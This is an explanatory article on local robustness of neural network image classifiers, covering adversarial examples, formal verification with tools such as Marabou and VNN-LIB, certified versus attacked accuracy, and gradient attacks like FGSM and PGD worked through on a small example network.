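# Local robustness of classifiers as a provable property, and why data augmentation and adversarial training do not guarantee it

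## What adversarial examples are and what a robustness claim says

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph of a road sign "stop" or "speed limit". An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong class. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if it gives the right class to every input within a stated distance of it. This is a mathematical property of one classifier at one input, and it can be proved or refuted. It is easier to train the classifier on altered inputs and then measure how often an attack still succeeds, but a good result doesn't rule out adversarial examples that nobody has found.

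### Classifiers, logits and the loss

The classifiers are mostly neural networks. A network takes a list of numbers as input. For a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard benchmark, the list has 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image. The network computes a score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest logit. It has layers of units between the input and the logits. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant, and applies a non-linear function to the result. A very popular choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

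Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.6)
- logit of A = 0.5 · h1
- logit of B = 10 · h2

At the input (0, 0), h1 is 2.2 and h2 is 0 because its sum is negative. The logits are 1.1 for A and 0 for B, so the network predicts A. At (1, 1), h1 is 4.2 and h2 is 0.4. The logits are 2.1 for A and 4 for B, so the network predicts B. The margin is the required class's logit minus the highest other logit, and a negative margin means the network misclassifies the input. If we require class A around (0, 0), the margin is 1.1 at (0, 0) and −1.9 at (1, 1).

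A loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on an input whose correct class we know. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(B − A)) for two classes when A is correct. It is about 0.29 at (0, 0) and 2.04 at (1, 1). The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each variable, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that variable changes. Training uses the slopes with respect to the network's weights to adjust the weights and lower the loss. Most attacks, in some form, keep the weights fixed and use the slopes with respect to the pixels to adjust the pixels and raise the loss.

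### How far is "slightly"?

A norm measures the size of an alteration. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, and the Euclidean norm is straight-line distance. If an attacker moves the input (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.4), the alteration has size 0.4 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. In two dimensions, the Euclidean ball is a disc and the maximum-norm ball is a square with sides of length 2ε.

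The most common value of ε for colour photographs is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1, which makes one step of brightness 1/255. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 such values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours). With ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm, an adversary may shift each value independently by up to eight steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range.

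Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a classifier should not respond to differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, because an 8-bit image discards them. This argument does not cover changes as large as 8/255, where the reason to expect the same classification is that people would still see the same picture.

### The discovery

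Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would make the network assign a different class they chose. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, classify a random selection of pictures as "ostrich", with an average distortion of 0.0065.

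These networks did very well on unseen images but failed on images very close to their training images, where researchers had assumed they would be reliable. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design, or networks that the team had trained on a separate half of the data, so the errors were not peculiar to one training run. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on natural data but fail elsewhere.

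Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, making them barely legible to a person, and the network still classified 51% correctly. It classified none correctly when the digits were adversarial, with a distortion of about 0.06. Testing that network only with random noise would have given a very misleading impression of its robustness.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that a small change to an image can have a large effect because the effects of changing each pixel add up. If a unit sums 3,072 pixel values with weights of average size 0.05, moving one pixel by 8/255 changes the sum by about 0.0016. Moving every pixel by that amount, each in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, changes the sum by about 4.8. Random noise does not add up like this because its effects mostly cancel. Linear classifiers have the same weakness, so it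 does not require the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, which earlier guesses had blamed.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field back to 2004 and call the common 2014 start date a misconception. In 2004, researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email would get it past a linear spam filter without making it much harder to read. Later work showed that even the best image classifiers could be fooled, and by changes nobody could see.

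### What was tried, and what is true of the whole ball

A robustness claim is meaningless without a threat model, which states what the adversary knows and what it may change. Biggio and Roli define one by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) gives the standard version. The adversary wants any wrong class (or a particular one), knows the network's weights and defence in full, and may add to the input any change of size at most ε. It may not alter the training data or the weights. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside a maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255, and a robustness claim about that ball does not cover it.

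An engineer who reports that a classifier is robust at some image may mean that she tried a number of alterations within the ball and the class never changed. That claim covers only the finitely many inputs she tried. She may instead mean local robustness, which is a claim about every input in the ball. If pixel values can be any real numbers, the ball contains infinitely many inputs. If they are rounded to 8 bits, the number is finite but still too large to test one by one. When each pixel value can change by at most eight steps, the ball around a CIFAR-10 image can contain 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with nearly 3,800 digits.

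A single input in the ball that the classifier assigns to the wrong class is a counterexample, and it disproves local robustness there. But failing to find a counterexample does not prove robustness, however long the search ran, because one may exist among the inputs that were not checked.

The ball of radius 1 around (0, 0) in the maximum norm is the square from −1 to 1 in each input. In this square, the small network predicts B only where x1 + x2 exceeds 1.8, which is a triangle at one corner that covers 0.5% of the area. Somebody who tests 100 random points has about a 61% chance of missing the triangle and finding no errors, even though the classifier is not locally robust on the square. If the radius is 0.8 instead, x1 + x2 cannot exceed 1.6, so h2 and the logit of B are always 0, while the logit of A never drops below 0.3. This proves that the network predicts A everywhere in the smaller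 square, so no points need to be tested.

On real images, random sampling and proof can give very different results. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, measured robustness by sampling randomly from the ball and got scores of 100% and over 98% under two definitions of robustness. They called these scores deceptively high. Marabou, a program that tries to prove such properties, could establish robustness for at most 1.5% of images on their ordinarily trained networks, whichever definition they used.

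How well a network resists an attack depends on what the attacker knew and how hard it tried, but local robustness depends only on which inputs are in the ball, so a proof of it holds even against an adversary who knows everything. A claim of local robustness is also easier to refute if it is wrong, because a single counterexample disproves the certificate for a particular image. As Jung and Szyller point out, a reported accuracy under attack already allows for some failures, so one more adversarial example barely changes it.

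### Three accuracies and their order

Local robustness concerns one input. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers use three distinct counts over a test set.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier classifies correctly and at which a verifier, such as Marabou, has proved it locally robust. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and at which it is locally robust, whether or not anyone has proved it. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a specific attack has perturbed the images to cause errors.

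If the verifier is sound, meaning that it never proves anything false, then every certified image is truly robust. And if an image is truly robust, every input in its ball gets the right class, including whatever input the attack comes up with, so the image survives the attack. The certified images are therefore a subset of the truly robust ones, which are a subset of the survivors:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

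Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, arrive at the same interval. The interval holds only if all the counts use the same images and the same ball, and the attack stays inside that ball.

Suppose a verifier proves 35 of 100 test images robust and an attack breaks 50, counting any that the classifier gets wrong unaltered. The other 15 are undecided, neither proved robust nor broken. Certified accuracy is 35%, accuracy under attack is 50%, and the true robust accuracy is somewhere from 35% to 50%. If a stronger attack then breaks 9 of the undecided images and a verifier given more time proves another 4 robust, the interval shrinks to between 39% and 41%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the lower accuracy under the stronger attack is just a better estimate of its robustness. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) makes this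 point about upper bounds like accuracy under attack.

For some real networks the interval is narrow. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to make its robustness easier to prove. At 8/255 it kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, and they could certify 35.84%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of less than one percentage point. Another network, which they trained only on attacked images, reached 41.99% under the same attacks, but its certified accuracy was roughly zero. The verifier failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each. The second network may be robust on more images than the first or on far fewer, so its higher accuracy under attack does not show that it is more robust.

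The ordering can also reveal mistakes. If certified accuracy exceeds accuracy under attack on the same images and ball, something is wrong, perhaps in the verifier. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports the expected order at every attack strength and takes it as a sign that the certificates are correct. This is fairly weak evidence, since a verifier with a modest error rate would usually produce the same order.

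### Who makes these claims

Researchers try to prove robustness, rather than some other property, partly because it can be stated mathematically. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, observes that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a classifier does it correctly. One can still state that small changes to a particular picture must not change the classifier's answer.

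Researchers use the resulting percentages to compare training methods, while engineers and regulators use them as evidence that a system is fit for service. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, list driver assistance, aircraft collision avoidance, reactor monitoring and medical devices as areas where neural networks are already used and a failure could kill people. Their own test case is a lower-stakes classifier that decides whether a picture of the Martian surface contains frost.

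EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, expects evidence that an AI-based system performs safely within its declared operating conditions, and it counts robustness testing as part of that evidence. A NASA summary lists the lack of any robustness guarantee among the challenges behind EASA's first guidelines on machine learning. Testing does not provide such a guarantee, but proofs exist for some very small networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies the program Marabou to a classifier for a space application. Marabou can return a proof, a counterexample or "inconclusive", and it always reached a definite answer on networks with a single layer of ten neurons.

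## Writing local robustness as a property that can be checked

Someone must state a property precisely, in a form a machine can read, before a program such as Marabou can prove it. "The classifier is robust at this photograph" doesn't specify which class the classifier should give, which photographs count as nearby, or what happens when two classes tie, and each of these choices changes what a proof would establish.

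### The input, the class and the set

After picking the input x0, an engineer has to pick the required class, which can be the true label of x0 or the class the network currently predicts there. *Proving Neural Network Robustness*, a tutorial for the specification language Vehicle, uses the true label. An example from DNNV, a toolkit for writing the same kind of specification, runs the network on x0 and requires the class it predicts.

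Requiring the true label and requiring the network's current prediction amount to the same property when the network classifies x0 correctly. When it misclassifies x0, the true-label property is false, because x0 itself is a counterexample, but the current-prediction property may well be true, and a proof of it would show that the network gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Reporting certified accuracy therefore requires the true label. In deployment, nobody knows the true label of a new image, so the current prediction is the only option. A proof then shows that no small alteration to the image would have changed the answer, but not that the answer is correct.

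The property must also define the perturbation set. In the maximum norm, each pixel may change by up to ε, but it must stay within the range that an image file can hold, usually 0 to 1. With an ε of 0.05, a pixel with the value 0.02 can therefore range from 0 to 0.07. Without the range limit, the set includes invalid images with negative brightness, and a verifier may return one of them as a counterexample. Many networks also expect normalized pixels, in which case ε must be rescaled too. If normalization subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of 0.25, an ε of 8/255 on the original scale becomes about 0.125.

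The norm also determines which tools can be used. Wurm (2024) points out in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that, of the usual norms, only the maximum norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels, lead to linear constraints. A Euclidean ball needs a quadratic constraint. Marabou handles only linear arithmetic, so the Vehicle tutorial warns that it may not be able to verify a specification that uses Euclidean distance.

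### From "highest score" to the sign of one number

Write f_j(x) for the logit of class j at the input x, and let A be the required class. Local robustness in the maximum norm is then the following statement:

for every x with |x_i − x0_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i ≤ 1 at every pixel i, f_A(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than A.

The condition "A has the highest score" can be written as one inequality for each other class, which gives nine for the ten digits of MNIST. Each inequality is linear in the logits. There is no need to convert the logits into probabilities first, because softmax, the usual conversion, keeps them in the same order.

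The inequalities can be merged into one, because the margin is positive exactly when A beats every rival. So the property holds exactly when

the minimum of the margin over the perturbation set is greater than 0.

This minimum exists because a network's logits vary continuously and the set is closed and bounded. Checking a claim about infinitely many inputs therefore reduces to finding the sign of one number, though this can still take very long. Wurm proves that deciding the property is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks in the maximum norm. Roughly, this means that a false claim always has a refutation that is quick to check, but no known method is fast on every network.

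The small network from the introduction has two inputs and no pixel range. Around (0, 0) with ε = 1 and required class A, its specification is:

for all x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, 0.5 · ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.2) > 10 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.6).

As the introduction showed, this is false, but it becomes true with ε = 0.8. The minimum margins are −1.9 and 0.3.

### Why a tool receives a description of a counterexample

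Verifiers are built to look for values that satisfy a list of conditions. Local robustness is a statement about every x, which does not have that form, but its negation does:

there is an x in the perturbation set with f_j(x) ≥ f_A(x) for at least one class j other than A.

These conditions describe a counterexample. If they have a solution, they are satisfiable and the solution refutes the property. If the tool shows that they have no solution, they are unsatisfiable and the property is proved. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets out this convention for the field's annual contest between verifiers.

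The contest uses a common language, VNN-LIB. In the style of its version 2.0, and leaving out the opening line with the version number, the negated specification of the small network looks like this:

```
(declare-network example
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0]  1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1]  1.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
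```

Indices start at zero, so X[0] is x1, Y[0] is the logit of A and Y[1] is the logit of B. The comparison sign comes before the two values it compares. The first four assertions define the square, and the last requires B to score at least as high as A. A verifier should report that the assertions are satisfiable, for instance at (1, 1). If the engineer changes every 1.0 to 0.8, it should report that they are unsatisfiable.

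It is easy to write a query whose result doesn't show whether the classifier is robust. If she writes the property itself, Y[0] > Y[1], in the last line rather than its negation, the verifier finds the conditions satisfiable, with (0, 0) as a solution. This shows only that one input gets class A. If there are ten classes and she joins the nine comparisons with "and" instead of "or", an unsatisfiable result shows only that no input lets all nine rivals match or beat A together, but one rival is enough for an error. Vehicle avoids the second mistake by making a separate query for each rival, so its log for an MNIST image reads "9/9 queries complete".

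Until recently, the language itself was a source of error. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 had no formal grammar or defined meaning, and that the makers of different verifiers ended up supporting incompatible variants. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the replacement in December 2025. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 contest had a version in the new language.

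The word "real" in the fragment also means that the verifier may treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues warn that a result obtained this way may be unsound.

Rounding matters most close to a tie. At (0.9, 0.9) both logits of the small network are exactly 2. This tie fails the strict inequality above but passes under Wurm's encoding, which uses "at least as high". Earlier editions of the contest accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. But loosening the conditions can make an unsatisfiable problem satisfiable, so one verifier could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet its conditions exactly. A counterexample whose outputs met their conditions only to within 0.0001 was not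 penalised, but it could not overturn another tool's proof.

### The robust radius

A counterexample in one ball also lies in every larger ball around the same input, so if the property holds for some ε, it holds for every smaller ε. Each input therefore has a single threshold, the robust radius, which is the largest ε for which the property holds. (With a strict inequality, the property fails at the threshold itself, where a tie occurs, but this makes no practical difference.) The small network's robust radius at (0, 0) is 0.9.

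*Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues) calls the largest perturbation size at which a classifier is still robust around a given input the critical ε. It lists other names in use, among them "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound". The minimum adversarial distortion, the size of the smallest change that causes an error, describes the same threshold. Any verifier can find the critical ε by binary search. For the small network, a proof at 0.8 and a counterexample at 1 place it between those values, and a query at about 0.9 halves the interval. If the verifier runs out of time, the search ends with an interval instead of a number.

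The robustness radius gives more information than a yes or no at one ε. Two networks can have the same certified accuracy at ε = 0.03 while one fails on most images at 0.031 and the other stays robust up to 0.1. Bosman and colleagues therefore report the distribution of radii over a set of images. For 11 of the 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks they studied first, this distribution was consistent with a log-normal, a skewed shape in which most inputs have small radii and a few have much larger ones.

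### Four definitions of robustness

"Robust" has several formal definitions, and Casadio and colleagues compared four of them. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives at x, and let p_A(x) be the probability of the required class. The size of a change in p is the largest change in any one probability. The last column applies each definition to the small network around (0, 0).

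| Definition | Demand on every x in the ε-ball | Small network, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | A has the highest score | Holds |
| Strong classification robustness | p_A(x) ≥ η | Holds for η = 0.52 (the lowest value is 0.57) |
| Standard robustness | p(x) differs from p(x0) by at most δ | Holds for δ = 0.2, fails for δ = 0.1 |
| Lipschitz robustness | p(x) differs from p(x0) by at most L times the distance from x0 to x | Holds for L = 0.25, fails for L = 0.2 |

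Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness whenever η is above one half. The probabilities add up to 1, so if class A has more than half, every other class has less than half. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, since A might have 0.41 and B 0.59. The reverse implication also fails. With three classes at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, A has the highest probability but does not reach an η of 0.52. People use the strong version because training needs a quantity with a useful slope, and "which score is highest" does not have one.

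Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because every x in the ball is within ε of x0 and the output can therefore change by at most εL. In the table, L = 0.25 and ε = 0.8 give δ = 0.2. The converse does not hold. Suppose an output changes by 0.05 within the first 0.001 of distance from x0 and then stays flat. With ε = 0.1, it satisfies standard robustness for δ = 0.05. It violates Lipschitz robustness for L = 0.5, even though εL is also 0.05, because that constant allows a change of only 0.0005 at a distance of 0.001. Casadio and colleagues say that some models satisfy the standard definition but fail the Lipschitz one for every L. This can happen only if the output is infinitely steep at x0, so it cannot happen in ReLU networks, which consist of finitely many linear pieces. For these networks some L always works, but it may be very large.

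Neither standard robustness nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues show this with a handwritten digit that the network gives a 51% chance of being a 7. Suppose a small perturbation lowers this to 49% and the answer changes to 9. Standard robustness holds because the output has moved by two percentage points, which any reasonable δ allows, but classification robustness fails because the class has changed. If the perturbation instead raises the chance of a 7 from 51% to 91%, classification robustness holds because the class stays the same, but standard robustness fails because the output has moved by 40 points.

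They add that the two definitions agree when the network is confident, which is true in only one direction. If A leads every other class by more than 2δ at x0, standard robustness implies classification robustness, because A can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ. For example, if a network gives the class 7 a probability of 85%, that class leads by at least 70 points, so any δ below 35 points is small enough. Classification robustness doesn't imply standard robustness even at high confidence, because a fall from 95% to 55% keeps the class but breaks standard robustness for any δ below 40 points. Some provably robust classifiers get their certificates from the same calculation with a Lipschitz bound, where the lead has to exceed 2εL.

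Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding both classification definitions, because they can make inconsistent demands near a boundary between classes. But someone making a claim about a classifier's decisions needs to know whether the class changes, and a bound on how far a probability moves doesn't settle that. Classification robustness also has no second parameter to justify, whereas few people could say what L should be for a picture of a digit. Certified accuracy and the robustness benchmarks in the verification contest use this definition, and it is what "local robustness" means without further qualification.

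### Why it cannot hold at every input

If the inputs form one connected space, no classifier that uses at least two classes can be robust at every input x0, however small ε is.

If input a gets class A and input b gets class B, any walk from a to b in steps no longer than ε includes a stop where the classifier is not locally robust. If it were locally robust at every stop, each stop would have the same class as the one before it, and b would get class A. On the small network with ε = 0.3, four steps of 0.25 in each coordinate lead from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The first four stops get class A and the last gets B, so the network is not locally robust at (0.75, 0.75) or at (1, 1).

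*The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) concludes that the robustness of such classifiers "cannot be certified". This is correct for robustness at every input, but it does not invalidate a proof of robustness at a chosen input. It does imply that proofs at a thousand test images, even if they all succeed, do not guarantee robustness at the next image.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, fix this requirement by letting the classifier abstain. They add an extra output, ⊥, for "no answer", and call a classifier globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, where ⊥ does not count as a class. A classifier can achieve this by answering only where a verifier can prove local robustness at radius ε/2 and abstaining elsewhere. If two inputs within ε of each other both get an answer, their midpoint is within ε/2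 of each, so it has the same class as both, and the two answers must agree.

With ε = 0.3, the small network would abstain wherever x1 + x2 lies between 1.5 and 2.1, a strip around the boundary at 1.8 that contains both problem points on the walk. A classifier that always abstains meets the definition, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of ordinary inputs that the classifier answers correctly.

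Other definitions require robustness only for inputs that the network classifies confidently. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) looks for the smallest confidence above which every input of a class withstands the perturbation. However, a confidently classified input can still lie close to a decision boundary. If confidence is measured by the margin, the small network is most confident of class A where x1 + x2 = 1.6, which is only 0.1 from the boundary in the maximum norm. For ε = 0.15, any threshold low enough to include some inputs of class A therefore includes inputs that the perturbation can push across the boundary. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) lists several further definitions and concludes that the field has yet to settle on one, so the phrase "globally robust" is ambiguous without a formula.

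### When the required class is wrong

A specification assumes that every input in the ball belongs to the required class. A verifier does not check this assumption, which is sometimes false.

If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is in both balls, so the specification requires the classifier to give it both labels, which is impossible. An engineer can check for this before she trains or proves anything by computing the distances between differently labelled images in her data. If the smallest distance is 0.1, no classifier can meet the specification at both of those images when ε is 0.05 or more.

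Passing this check is not enough, because a ball can contain an image of another class that is not in the data. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For a given MNIST digit, their automatic method found the closest digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it while staying inside the ball. They also made some images by hand. People then labelled the results, and an attempt succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a new label. At ε = 0.4 in the maximum norm, the automatic method succeeded on 37 of 100 digits and the manual one on 88. At ε = 0.3, they succeeded on 21 and 26.

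A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 agreed with the human labels on 60% of the automatic images and 12% of the manual ones. The proofs were correct. The network gave every image in the ball the original label, as the specification required, but that label was wrong for many of these images. A higher certified accuracy at this ε would have made the network worse at recognising digits.

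Choosing a better distance won't solve the problem in general. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always ranks images of the same class as closer than images of other classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. In practice, the solution is to use a smaller ε. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness in balls large enough to show the effect. At 8/255 on colour photographs, a perturbation is much less able to turn one object into another.

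At moderate radii, the problem appears as counterexamples that a sensible person would dismiss. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues describe a digit labelled 0 that could pass for a 6. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, found a nearby image that the network classified as a 6 and reported a violation. To estimate how common this is, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues used a panel of other networks in place of a human expert and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel agreed on. By this standard, 6.9% of the counterexamples for MNIST networks (at ε = 0.03 and 0.05) and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 networks (at ε = 0.03) were not real errors.

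The panel was too strict. Afzal and colleagues checked its verdicts by eye on one network for each dataset and counted 79 dubious counterexamples out of 695 for MNIST (11%) and 35 out of 615 for CIFAR-10 (6%). (The paper's text gives 12.86% for MNIST, which doesn't match its own counts.) Roughly nine in ten counterexamples at these radii were therefore genuine, so a failed proof shouldn't be dismissed on the grounds that the image was probably ambiguous.

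They also change the specification so that it allows a set of labels. A counterexample is then an image in the ball for which some class outside the set has a logit at least as high as that of every allowed class. This negated form is still a list of linear comparisons. For one doubtful 7 that could also be a 1, the verifier had first found an image that the network classified as a 1. With both labels allowed, it found one that the network classified as an 8, which is clearly wrong.

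### Perturbation sets that are not balls

The method can use input sets other than a ball. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) defines a counterexample by three conditions: the new input must be admissible, it must be close enough to the original, and it must change the network's behaviour in the specified way. An engineer who cares about lighting can change only the first condition.

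Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, wrote local robustness as a checkable property for an Airbus prototype that sorts small grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and empty background. A brightness change adds the same number b to every pixel, with b between −β and β. A contrast change multiplies every pixel's difference from a fixed mean by a factor c, with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. For a given image, the images that each type of change can produce form a line segment in a space of 1,024 dimensions, one for each pixel.

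Verifiers take boxes as input regions, so Elboher and colleagues put an extra layer in front of the network. For brightness, this layer takes the original pixels and one new input, b, which it adds to each pixel. Fixing the pixels at their original values and letting b vary from −β to β turns the segment into an ordinary box. If the pixels can also vary by up to ε, the same query covers noise and brightness together. Contrast is harder to handle because it multiplies the pixels by c, and a product of two varying quantities isn't linear. The pixels must therefore be built into the new layer as constants, which requires a separate network for every image and leaves no direct way to combine contrast with noise.

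They found the classifier considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast and called this somewhat reassuring, since lighting is hard to control outdoors. But part of this result holds for any classifier. A brightness change of at most 0.1 alters no pixel by more than 0.1, so the whole brightness segment lies inside the noise ball of the same size, and so does the contrast segment. A network that withstands all noise of size 0.1 must therefore withstand both, so no network could be more sensitive to brightness or contrast than to noise of the same size. To judge whether lighting is a threat, we need to know what values of β and γ occur on a real runway.

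Text needs a different construction because words cannot change by 0.01. A language classifier first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called its embedding. An engineer can draw a box in the embedding space, such as the smallest one that contains the embeddings of a sentence and several paraphrases. The specification then gives an interval for each number, as it does for images. VNN-LIB also allows a union of several boxes, which can fit scattered paraphrases more closely than one large box. However, most points in a box are not the embedding of any sentence, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text. A paraphrase that the engineer didn't think of may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

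## Testing the property by attack, and what a failed attack shows

An attack searches the perturbation set for a counterexample. A failed search does not prove that none exists, but engineers still rely on attacks because they take little compute and run on networks of almost any size.

### Following the gradient

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in their 2014 paper. It takes one step. With L for the loss and y for the correct class, the new input is

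x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The tester computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, then raises the pixel by ε if the slope is positive and lowers it by ε if negative. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of size ε in the maximum norm would raise it more. In the Euclidean norm, the best single step has length ε and follows the direction of the gradient.

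Real networks aren't linear, so the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

next x = P(x + η · sign(∇L(x, y))).

Here η is the step size, and P moves any point that has left the ball back into it. In the maximum norm, P clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. The first run usually starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball. Each further run from a new random point is called a restart, and one successful run is enough to show that the classifier is not robust at that image.

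The tester has to choose the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts and the loss. She also chooses between an untargeted attack, which is meant to lower the correct class's score relative to all the others, and a targeted one, which is meant to raise the score of one wrong class. A targeted attack needs a separate run for each target.

### The attack on the small network

In the square around (0, 0) with ε = 1 and required class A, the small network's margin depends only on s = x1 + x2. The margin is 1.1 + 0.5s when s is at most 1.6. Above 1.6, the second unit switches on and the margin becomes 17.1 − 9.5s, which falls to zero at s = 1.8 and to −1.9 at the corner (1, 1).

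At the centre the margin is 1.1, and the loss has a slope of about −0.125 in each input. FGSM therefore lowers both inputs and lands on (−1, −1), where the margin is 0.1 and the network still predicts A. PGD with steps of 0.1 reaches the same corner after ten steps, each of which lowers the margin by 0.1. It stays there because every further step leaves the square and P reverses it. PGD misses the counterexample at (1, 1). To reach it from the centre, PGD would first have to pass through points where the margin is as high as 1.9, but it moves in the direction that lowers the margin.

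More steps or a different step size would not help. Wherever s is below 1.6, the gradient points towards (−1, −1), so only a run that starts with s above 1.6 ends at (1, 1). These starting points form a triangle covering 2% of the square. The probability that 20 random restarts all miss it is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. The tester would need 149 restarts for a 95% chance of starting in the triangle at least once. Following the gradient is still better than sampling at random, because the counterexamples cover only 0.5% of the square.

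Someone attacking a real network doesn't know the 2%, only that 20 random restarts failed. She can conclude, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of starting points lead her attack to a counterexample. A thousand failures would lower that bound to about 0.3%, but no number of failures would lower it to zero.

She could break the small network immediately by trying the four corners of the square. But the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2^3,072 corners, and the worst input in the ball may not be at any of them.

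### Gradient masking and margin losses

In the small network the gradient is correct but leads to the wrong corner. In other networks the attack has no useful gradient to follow. If z_i is the logit of class i and p_i its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + the sum of p_i · ∇z_i over all classes i other than y.

When the network assigns the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero.

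Multiplying both logits of the small network by 100 changes none of its predictions or counterexamples. But the margin at the centre becomes 110, and the probability of B falls to about 10⁻⁴⁸, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never leaves the centre. This is gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to the attack although the counterexamples remain. Rounding the pixels before classification also causes gradient masking, because a rounded value has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Randomness inside the classifier makes the gradient noisy, and testers deal with that by averaging the gradient over many evaluations.

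Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the scaling problem in a published CIFAR-10 classifier. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much more effective.

A margin loss avoids most of this trouble. The best-known one, from Carlini and Wagner, is the margin with its sign reversed:

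CW loss = (highest other logit) − z_y.

It is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. On the rescaled small network its slopes are −50 at the centre, so PGD moves again (to the wrong corner, as before). An extreme scale could still cause rounding problems, so Croce and Hein divide by another difference of logits:

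DLR loss = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". It doesn't change if you multiply all the logits by a positive constant or add a constant to all of them. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the small network.

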